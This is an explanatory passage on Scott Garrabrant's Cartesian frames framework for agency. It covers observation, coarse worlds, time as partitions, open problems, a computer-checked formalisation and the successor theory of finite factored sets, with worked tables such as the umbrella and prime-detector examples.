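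In a Cartesian frame, an all-powerful agent observes nothing and a powerless bystander observes everything, though Garrabrant concedes that one might have expected the reverse. He explains that frames describe an agent's choices, so the closest thing to an input is something the agent can condition its choices on. An agent that determines the weather can't also condition on it, since it could then choose sun if it rains and rain if it doesn't. This use of "observe" is consistent but far from the ordinary one, since a stone observes everything and an agent doesn't need to have or gain any information to observe.

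In reply to a reader, Garrabrant suggested a weaker notion that may fit philosophical intuition better. One first externalises S, which moves the choice of S from the agent to the environment, and then checks whether the remaining agent observes S. This deals with half of the puzzle. Externalising the weather from the all-powerful agent gives C₂, whose agent observes the rain, and it leaves C₁ unchanged, so the person there still doesn't observe the rain. But it also leaves the bystander unchanged, so the bystander still has one row and still observes everything.

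### The same agent, described more coarsely

Observation also depends on how much detail the possible worlds include. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild define a coarse version of a set of worlds W as a smaller set V of less detailed worlds, together with a function p that maps W onto V. Replacing each entry w in a frame with p(w) coarsens the frame. In their example, a person may or may not ask for chocolate, and the environment determines which fruit there is and whether there is any chocolate. If the worlds specify only how much the person enjoys the snack, and apples and oranges are equally enjoyable, the four columns reduce to two. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild connect this with the statistician Leonard Savage's problem of what guarantees that the best act in a simplified decision problem is also the best in a more detailed one.

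In *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, the fifth post, Garrabrant describes an AI that receives a number and has to say whether it is prime. Computing the answer takes energy and makes the machine hot. The AI can also answer without thinking and stay cold, or waste energy and then give a fixed answer. Each world records whether the number was prime, whether the answer was right, and whether the machine got hot.

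| Prime detector | number is prime | number is not prime |
|---|---|---|
| compute, answer correctly | prime, right, hot | not prime, right, hot |
| compute, answer incorrectly | prime, wrong, hot | not prime, wrong, hot |
| say "prime" without thinking | prime, right, cold | not prime, wrong, cold |
| say "not prime" without thinking | prime, wrong, cold | not prime, right, cold |
| waste energy, say "prime" | prime, right, hot | not prime, wrong, hot |
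| waste energy, say "not prime" | prime, wrong, hot | not prime, right, hot |

The AI does not observe whether the number is prime. If it did, it would have an option that matches "say 'prime' without thinking" on primes and "say 'not prime' without thinking" on other numbers. That option's row would be right and cold in both columns, and no such row exists. Each column has four different entries, so observing primality would require all 16 combinations, and the machine has only six.

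If the worlds leave out temperature, the last two rows become duplicates of the two above them. Merging the duplicates leaves four rows, which pair each possible result for a prime with each possible result for a non-prime. This table has the same shape as C₂, so the AI can observe whether the number is prime.

Garrabrant explains that a conditional policy has to be indistinguishable from one fixed option where S holds and from another where it doesn't. Something inside the machine always differs between working out an answer and giving the same answer without working it out, so the machine counts as observing only under a description that ignores this difference. Any real observer has to do something in order to observe, so most would presumably not count as observing under a sufficiently detailed description.

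If both descriptions can express S, an agent that observes S under the detailed description also observes it under the coarse one, but the reverse does not always hold. Control of S is the same under both, so an agent can lose control through coarsening only when the coarse worlds no longer express the property. For example, the atmosphere controls whether it traps sunlight if the worlds record that, but not if they record only "hot", "neutral" and "cool".

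### Four ways to say the same thing

Garrabrant's eleventh post gives eight definitions of observation and proves them equivalent. Several come in pairs, where one definition requires that suitable parts exist and the other specifies how to construct them, so the eight express four ideas. All eight can be extended from a single property to any finite division of the worlds into cases.

The first idea is again the conditional one. For every way of assigning an option to each case, the agent must have an option that follows the assignment. With four options and two kinds of weather, C₂ has 16 assignments, and its four rows cover them all. For example, "follow u↔s if it rains and u if it is sunny" gives nr in rain and us in sun, the same outcomes as the row u↔s.

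The second uses assumptions and the product, the combination in which the environment picks the game. Assuming rain in C₂ gives the rain frame, assuming sun gives the sun frame, and the product of the two is C₂ again. In general, an agent observes S exactly when the product of the frame assuming S and the frame assuming not S gives back the original frame. *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* describes an agent that observes S as splitting into two agents, one promised that S holds and the other promised that it does not.

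This gives a second proof that nothing is both controllable and observable in a frame with at least one column. If S is both, the whole agent can ensure S, and so can both parts, because a product can ensure only what both of its parts can. One part comes with the promise that S fails, so it can ensure S only if it has no columns. The agent can also prevent S, so by the same reasoning the other part has no columns either, and the whole frame has none.

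The third idea uses the tensor, which joins two agents into a team. An agent is powerless outside S if every column with an entry outside S has the same entry in all its rows. An agent observes S if its frame is equivalent to the tensor of two frames, one whose agent is powerless outside S and one whose agent is powerless outside the complement of S. In C₂, the first agent on the team can affect the outcome only when it rains.

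| Rainy-day agent | rain | sun, umbrella | sun, no umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| umbrella if it rains | ur | us | ns |
| no umbrella if it rains | nr | us | ns |

The second member, the sunny-day agent, chooses between us and ns when the sun shines and has no influence over the choice between ur and nr. Each member treats the other's decision as part of the environment.

As with Alice and Bob at the button, both tables must yield the same world in every column of the tensor. If the rainy-day agent gets the column "rain", its choice makes the world ur or nr, and the sunny-day agent must get the matching column, in which it is powerless. If the rainy-day agent gets a sunny column instead, the sunny-day agent must get the column "sun", and its choice decides which of the two sunny columns the rainy-day agent gets. There are no other solutions, so the team's table has two columns and four pairs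 of choices, which makes it C₂.

The fourth idea is to move the weather into the agent and then back out. Internalising the weather in C₂ produces a frame with one column and eight rows, one row for each pair of an old option and a kind of weather. Merging duplicate rows leaves four: ur, nr, us and ns. Externalising the weather then takes away the agent's choice of rain or sun, but the agent still chooses what to do in each case, and the four possible plans are the rows of C₂. Garrabrant says that this ability to entangle its other choices with the weather is exactly what it means for the agent to observe the weather.

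C₁ fails each of the last three tests in the same way. The result is C₂ whether one assumes and takes the product, builds the two powerless agents and takes the tensor, or internalises and externalises. Each construction gives the person a window by adding every missing conditional plan. It does not change an agent that already had a window.

### Discarding worlds or leaving them alone

Garrabrant calls the product version updateful and the tensor version updateless. In the product, each part's agent can rely on some fact about the world, such as rain, so an updateful agent that sees rain discards the worlds in which it would have seen sun. In the tensor, each part's influence is limited instead. The sunny worlds are still there, but nothing the rainy-day agent does affects them. When an updateless agent sees rain, it becomes the version of itself that acts only in the rainy worlds.

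The two definitions are equivalent, so either view works when observation is perfect. Garrabrant prefers the tensor, though it is more complicated, because he expects it to work better when observation is imperfect. Suppose the window is dirty and the person sometimes sees rain on a sunny day. The part of the person that acts on seeing rain then has some effect on sunny worlds. One can still treat that part as a rainy-day agent with very little influence elsewhere, whereas a promise that it is raining would be false. The tensor's parts are also subagents of the original agent, while the product's parts are not, because the agent in the rain frame is stronger than the person at the window.

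This is a reason to expect a good theory of approximate observation, but it doesn't yet provide one. A frame has no probabilities and no distance between worlds, so there is no way to define a small effect within it.

### All or nothing

Shah calls the criterion "very black-or-white", because a single missing conditional policy is enough to make a property unobservable. Suppose we delete the row u↔s for the person at the window, perhaps because they would never carry an umbrella only on sunny days. They can still look out and take the umbrella exactly when it rains. But they no longer have the option "no umbrella if it rains, umbrella otherwise", so by the definition they don't observe the rain. Externalising the weather first doesn't help, because the environment already determines the weather. The definition seems too strict in this case, although it was too lenient in the bystander's.

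Garrabrant suggests several ways to relax the definition of observability. One is to ask whether an agent can distinguish two mutually exclusive properties S and T that don't cover every world. For any options a₀ and a₁, the agent would need an option that matches a₀ in S, a₁ in T, and either one elsewhere. Someone at a dirty window might then be able to distinguish a downpour from bright sun, with either option allowed in a drizzle. The original definition is the special case in which T is everything outside S.

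Another suggestion is to require only some conditional policies, such as those that vary continuously with what the agent observes. Garrabrant thinks this might allow the formalism to handle game theory, since two players could then each choose a probabilistic strategy while knowing the other's. With unrestricted policies, a player who wanted to match and one who wanted to mismatch would produce the same contradiction as an agent that observes what it controls. He also proposes extending observation to infinitely many cases. He bases his treatment of time on a further kind of partial observation, in which an agent observes something only for the purpose of its later choices.

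## How does the framework represent time, and what came after it?

A single row of a Cartesian frame can represent years of behaviour. For example, pressing a button every day for five years is one agent option, and the table doesn't mark the individual days. *Time in Cartesian Frames* (2020), the twelfth and last post in Garrabrant's sequence, shows how to separate an agent's earlier choices from its later ones.

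### Two players and three digits

In his example, Yosef and Zoe choose a three-digit binary number together. Yosef chooses the first digit, then Zoe chooses the second, then Yosef chooses the third. The possible worlds are the eight numbers from 000 to 111. Zoe can copy or negate Yosef's first digit (negating swaps 0 and 1), and Yosef can do the same with hers. Yosef's frame is

| Yosef | Zoe picks 0 | Zoe picks 1 | Zoe copies | Zoe negates |
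|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then 0 | 000 | 010 | 000 | 010 |
| 0, then 1 | 001 | 011 | 001 | 011 |
| 0, then copy Zoe | 000 | 011 | 000 | 011 |
| 0, then negate Zoe | 001 | 010 | 001 | 010 |
| 1, then 0 | 100 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| 1, then 1 | 101 | 111 | 111 | 101 |
| 1, then copy Zoe | 100 | 111 | 111 | 100 |
| 1, then negate Zoe | 101 | 110 | 110 | 101 |

Yosef does not observe Zoe's digit in this frame. To observe it, he would need to be able to condition any of his choices on it, including his first digit. For example, he would need an option that starts with 1 when Zoe picks 0 and with 0 when Zoe picks 1. No row does this, because the first digit never changes within a row. Yet Yosef can use Zoe's digit when he chooses the third digit, as the "copy Zoe" rows show.

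Garrabrant solves this by externalising the first digit, which moves that choice from Yosef to the environment. The original rows fall into two blocks of four, one for each first digit. The environment now chooses the block, and Yosef chooses a plan made up of one row from each block. This gives him 4 × 4 = 16 plans, which are the rows of the new frame. Merging duplicate columns leaves four, one for each combination of the first two digits. Each column has two possible entries, since only the third digit is undetermined, and the 16 rows cover every way of choosing one entry from each column. Any conditional plan built from these rows is therefore also a row, so Yosef observes Zoe's digit in the new frame.

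Yosef gains rows by giving up the choice of first digit because he must now say what he would do after either one. When he chose the first digit himself, he had 32 policies, since there are two choices of first digit and 16 ways to make the third digit depend on the first two. But a Yosef who starts with 0 never uses his instructions for what to do after a 1, and the reverse holds if he starts with 1. The unused instructions can take four forms, so the 32 policies give only eight different rows. When the environment chooses the first digit, both sets of instructions matter, so policies that differ in only one set give different rows.

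### Times as partitions

The general definition uses partitions, which divide the set of worlds W into non-overlapping parts. The question "What is the first digit?" corresponds to a partition with two parts. Externalising a partition T puts two agent options in the same block if they lead to the same part of T whatever the environment does. Garrabrant calls a partition V observable in C after time T if the agent observes V in the frame produced by externalising T.

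A partition of the possible worlds can represent a time because each world is usually a complete history. The partition for a given moment groups together the histories that agree up to that moment. At the start, all histories are in one group. The groups split as time passes, so each later partition is finer than the one before, and at the end every history is in its own group.

The umbrella worlds can form a short timeline in which one agent settles first the weather and then the umbrella. Externalising the weather gives C₂, the frame of the person at the window. Externalising the umbrella as well gives the frame of the powerless bystander. Every set of worlds counts as a property, including the empty set and W itself, so there are 16 properties.

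| Moment | Agent that remains | Properties it controls | Properties it observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | person and weather together | 14 | 2 |
| after the weather | person at the window | 4 | 4 |
| after the umbrella | powerless bystander | 0 | 16 |

However, the passing of time doesn't let the person in C₁ observe rain. Externalising the weather leaves C₁ unchanged, even though the weather is then settled. The person can observe rain only if the original frame already contains the conditional plans.

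The framework uses the updateless view of time, which keeps every world but distinguishes more of them as time passes. Garrabrant considers it better motivated than the updateful view, in which each moment eliminates some worlds.

### An agent and its later selves

Externalising each partition of a timeline in turn gives a sequence of frames. Garrabrant proves that each later agent is a multiplicative subagent of every earlier one, as a footballer is of a team. The proof splits an earlier agent's plan into two parts, one that determines what happens between the earlier time and the later one, and another that covers what to do from the later time onwards. The later agent keeps only the second part, and the first becomes part of its environment. In the example, the original Yosef chooses a first digit and one of the 16 plans, while the later Yosef chooses only the plan.

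The later Yosef is therefore the agent who persists from that time on, not a momentary slice of Yosef. Garrabrant thinks this is the more natural notion. Anyone who wants slices can take the sister of each later agent, meaning the rest of that agent's team. Here the sister is the Yosef who chooses only the first digit.

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild model one agent across time using a person who makes a promise. The promise makes the later self an additive subagent, with the same environment. The later Yosef, by contrast, has a different environment, because it now includes his own first digit.

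Along any such timeline, the set of properties the agent controls can only shrink, and the set it observes can only grow. The shrinking follows almost directly from the subagent relation. If the later agent can ensure a property, it has a plan that guarantees the property whatever happened in between. The earlier agent can adopt the same plan and act in any way in the meantime, so it can ensure the property too. The same argument works for preventing a property, and an agent controls a property when it can both ensure and prevent it.

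For the second half, suppose the earlier agent observes S. We need to show that for any two of the later agent's plans, the later agent also has a plan that matches the first where S holds and the second where it doesn't. Each plan names one option for every block, so we can build the new plan one block at a time. Because the earlier agent observes S, it has an option that gives the same result as the first plan's option for that block where S holds, and the same result as the second plan's option elsewhere. This option belongs to the same block, since each of its results is also a result of one of the two options. Together, the options chosen for each block form the later agent's conditional plan.

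Garrabrant describes time as "a sort of ritual" in which an agent gives up control of the world and gains the ability to condition on it.

### What Garrabrant left open

At the start of the series of posts, Garrabrant hoped to deduce time from a static set of worlds, but his definition doesn't do this because someone has to supply the sequence of partitions. In his comments on the last post, he wrote that much of what he wanted from frames concerned time and that he had "only really touched the surface".

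He also sketched a way to get time from the frame itself. It starts with every pair of partitions U and V such that some subagent can choose U while observing V. For each V, one can ask how fine U can be. For example, Yosef can choose both the first and the third digit if he doesn't have to observe anything, but only the third if he has to observe the second. Garrabrant thought this trade-off "looks a lot like time".

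An agent can observe more after some time has passed, or when the worlds are described less finely. For example, the machine observes whether a number is prime only if the worlds leave out the machine's temperature. Garrabrant suspected that one definition might cover both cases. A reader partly objected, replying that externalising a choice never changes which worlds appear in the table. Ignoring the temperature does change them, because it amounts to replacing every cold world with the matching hot one. No externalisation of the detailed frame can therefore produce the coarse one.

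Garrabrant called logical uncertainty a major open problem for the framework. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that already follow from what one knows. For example, someone who has not worked out whether a large number is prime has to consider both answers, though one is impossible. A Cartesian frame starts from a fixed set of possible worlds, and it is unclear which worlds belong in the set when the agent cannot tell what is possible.

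In a related puzzle, an agent receives a proof that it will take a certain action and then has to choose what to do. Its choice determines whether it receives the proof. Garrabrant wanted to say that deciding how to respond to the proof comes before the proof in "logical time", and that the full proof is therefore not a true input. He hoped that frames would help by making inputs and outputs a matter of degree, but he did not work this out.

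Frames also don't represent preferences. Garrabrant called the theory a calculus of what agents could do and suggested adding an account of what they should do. One reader hoped to use frames to distinguish goals about the world from goals about an agent's own inputs, but was unsure whether frames could express the difference. For example, a person who wants only to feel happy would accept direct brain stimulation, while a person who wants the world to be a certain way would not. The 2021 paper with Herrmann and Lopez-Wild notes that frames also lack probabilities over the environment's options.

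Garrabrant also thought that someone with more skill in category theory, the general study of mathematical structures and the maps between them, could greatly improve the framework by rewriting it. He expected stronger results for frames whose worlds are detailed enough to fit the division into agent and environment, meaning that if a₀ · e₀ = a₁ · e₁, then a₀ · e₀ = a₀ · e₁. C₁ and C₂ meet this condition. Alice's button frame does not, because its world "down" doesn't distinguish her pressing the button from someone else pressing it.

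### Checking the proofs by computer

Ramana Kumar, then a researcher at DeepMind, formalised Cartesian frames in HOL, a system of higher-order logic in which a computer checks every step of a proof. His formalisation was public by the time he mentioned it in the discussion published with Garrabrant's 2021 talk *Finite Factored Sets*.

In the comments on *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, Kumar posted a counterexample to Garrabrant's claim about what the agent of a sum controls. Garrabrant replied by noting the danger of proofs labelled "trivial". Nothing else seemed to depend on the claim.

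Kumar also found gaps in the proof that the multiplicative definition of observation agrees with the others. Under that definition, the person at the window is a team of a rainy-day agent and a sunny-day agent. The proof has to list every column of the team's table. When it rains, the sunny-day agent's choice should not affect which column the rainy-day agent faces. But if the rainy-day agent's table has two identical columns, the sunny-day agent's choice could switch between them without changing the resulting world. The original proof overlooked these extra combinations. Kumar repaired it, with help from Rohin Shah, by merging duplicate columns before building the team.

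A second gap concerned divisions of the worlds into more than two cases. The proof combines two cases into one and treats the product of their frames as the frame for the combined case. Kumar pointed out that the product and that frame cannot be identical up to relabelling if the agent has more than one option, because the product has more rows. With three options, for example, it has nine rows instead of three. The proof needs the frames to be equivalent after merging duplicates, and Kumar proved this for any two non-overlapping properties that the agent observes, again with Shah's help.

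The definitions also differed for a table with no rows and no columns, where the agent observes everything under one definition but not under the multiplicative one. Kumar confirmed that an explicit exception for agents with no options fixes this. The definitions are still equivalent apart from such degenerate cases, but the claim about sums was false.

### Finite factored sets

Garrabrant's next theory was partly a response to what had bothered him about frames. In AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), an interview with Daniel Filan, he explained that he had wanted to derive time and other notions that theories of agency usually take as basic. But a frame itself assumes that the agent's option and the environment's option can be varied independently, and he wanted to derive this independence too.

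Garrabrant presented the result in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021). A finite factored set is a finite set together with some partitions of it, called factors, such that choosing one part from each factor always picks out exactly one element. For example, the four umbrella worlds have the factors "rain or sun" and "umbrella or no umbrella". In his talk slides, Garrabrant defines the history of a partition as the smallest set of factors that determines it. One partition comes before another if its history is a proper subset of the other's. With these two factors, the weather comes before whether the umbrella matches the weather, because the match depends on both factors and the weather on only one.

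The choice of factors can be inferred from statistics. Suppose it rains on three days in ten, and the person at the window makes the right decision about the umbrella on nine days in ten, whatever the weather. Whether the umbrella matches the weather is then independent of the weather, and Garrabrant proves that in such a case the weather comes before the umbrella. Pearl's method cannot establish this order because its only variables here are the weather and the umbrella, and their correlation is compatible with either coming first. Garrabrant's method also uses "match or no match" as a variable, because it includes every partition of the worlds.

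Frames fit into this theory fairly directly. In the discussion of the talk, Garrabrant explained that the factored set corresponds to A × E, the set of pairs of an agent option and an environment option, rather than to W. A factored set with two factors and a map to W is a Cartesian frame, except that it doesn't specify which factor is the agent. With three factors, a single factor can represent a multiplicative subagent, and a pair of factors can represent the larger agent.

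Garrabrant also translated the general notion of a subagent. In the interview, he gave the example of a team that affects the world only through its official output. Anyone who knows the output learns nothing more about the world from a member's internal contributions. Under the new definition, C is a subagent of D if D's choice screens off C's choice from the world in this way. Unlike the definition for frames, this one stays the same when C and the world are swapped, and Garrabrant acknowledged that the translation may have lost something.

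Garrabrant thought that factored sets capture a meaningful notion of time and that Cartesian frames mostly fail to. He was less satisfied with how factored sets account for agents. He had liked to think of agency as a kind of time travel, in which the future affects the past through an agent's predictions. A theory that puts events in order leaves less room for this idea, and he told Filan that he felt more confused than before about how to define an agent. His slides list a successor to Cartesian frames as future work.

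### Who else has used frames

Garrabrant (2021) announced the papers on Cartesian frames and factored sets together, and noted that Herrmann and Lopez-Wild had rewritten the Cartesian frames paper for philosophers. Their version leaves out observation and the account of time in the last post.

*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* applies frames to worlds that contain several optimisers. It uses the basic table and Garrabrant's definitions of what an agent can ensure, prevent and control, which come from the opening of the sequence. It does not use the sequence's theory of subagents or time.

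The 2025 paper *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* resembles this work but does not build on it, and its references include neither Garrabrant nor Cartesian frames. Abel and colleagues do cite *Discovering Agents* (2023), which Kumar co-wrote, for the point that finding an agent in a causal model depends on a "frame", but there the word means a choice of variables. They mention a cut in a graph and a Markov blanket (a set of variables that statistically separates a system from its surroundings) as possible ways to define a boundary mathematically.
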